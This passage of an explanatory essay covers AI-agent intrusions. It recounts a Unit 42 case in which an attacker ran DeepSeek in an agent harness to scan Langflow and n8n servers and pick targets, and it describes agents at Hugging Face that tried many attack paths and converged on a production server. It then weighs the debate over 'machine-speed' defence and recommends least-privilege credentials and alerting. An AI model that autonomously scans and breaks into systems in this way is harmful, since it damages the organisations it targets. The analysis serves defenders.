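The last of these came to light because the agent made a mistake. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in a harness called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions over Telegram. While following one instruction, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the server could read the attacker's tools, target lists, command history and logs of the agent's sessions.

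Victims would have struggled to detect the agent from traffic volume, because most of the servers it checked would have recorded only a few requests. In one logged session, it looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84, only one of which had a vulnerable version, and failed to break in. It then compared 10 families of software and chose n8n, an automation tool with 25,209 exposed servers in China. It sampled about 100 of them and checked the software version on roughly 40, of which three were vulnerable. Its attempts on those failed too, because they required a login.

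Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes. That seems exaggerated, since a person with an ordinary script can also check the versions of 40 servers in minutes. Unlike such a script, the agent abandoned one product and chose another without being told to. The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 notebook servers. Across both methods, the attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets.

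These four cases are a small and biased sample. Security companies write about unusual intrusions and rarely about a scanner that a rate limit blocked. Timing and volume rules may stop many attacks that nobody investigates or attributes to an AI. Still, the cases show that defenders with detailed evidence relied mainly on what the attacker did, and used its pace to interpret that evidence.

### The dispute over machine speed

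Security companies often cite intrusions like these as proof that people can no longer respond fast enough. Rapid7, which sells detection services, argues that human attackers pause between stages, which gives defenders time to intervene. It says AI agents merge the stages into one continuous loop, making manual detection obsolete. An opinion piece in SC Media on the failure of "human-speed" defence urges companies to use AI to probe their own systems for chains of weaknesses, as an attacker would. Hugging Face also recommends using AI to keep pace.

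Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejected this argument on his site MalwareTech in September 2026. He points out that attacks have been automated for decades. The Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988, and WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a language model like ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He also thinks most criminals have little reason to adopt AI while they can buy reliable conventional tools. His main conclusion is that preventing attacks works better than reacting to them with AI.

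flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with that conclusion but objects to how Hutchins uses evidence. He accepts figures from the security company CrowdStrike for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average was 29 minutes and the fastest case 27 seconds. He rejects CrowdStrike's figure of 89% for AI-enabled attacks, although it comes from the same data and the same press release.

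Those breakout times, like the cases above, partly support both sides. A person paged within five minutes could often intervene before an average breakout but never before the fastest. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had hours in which an ordinary page, promptly answered, could have limited the damage. In Sysdig's case, five and a half minutes was too short for a person to receive an alert, understand it and act. Automatic suspension might have worked there, but it needs only a rule, not an AI. Hutchins's recommendations include automatic quarantine.

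His comparison with worms misses one difference. A worm repeats the same method on every machine it reaches, so fixing one flaw usually stops it. The agents at Hugging Face tried many methods against one company, returned to earlier leads and shared what worked. When one found a way to read data from a production server, hundreds of others soon stopped what they were doing and joined in. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which stresses how many paths an agent can test and how quickly it can replace the ones that fail. Most of the attempts at Hugging Face failed, Fortune (2026) notes, but together they got the agents in.

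That difference makes prevention more important, because an attacker who tries everything will find whatever weaknesses exist. Hugging Face had given one shared credential administrator rights on several clusters and let its programs reach a service that issues cloud credentials. It has since blocked access to that service across the cluster. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends similar measures, including short-lived credentials with as few rights as possible. It also recommends monitoring for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

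Tighter permissions also make alert rules simpler. If the reporting program's credential doesn't permit reading stored passwords, the cloud provider refuses the first attempt and logs the refusal. The program doesn't need to read them, so a defender could page someone after a single attempt instead of waiting for a burst.
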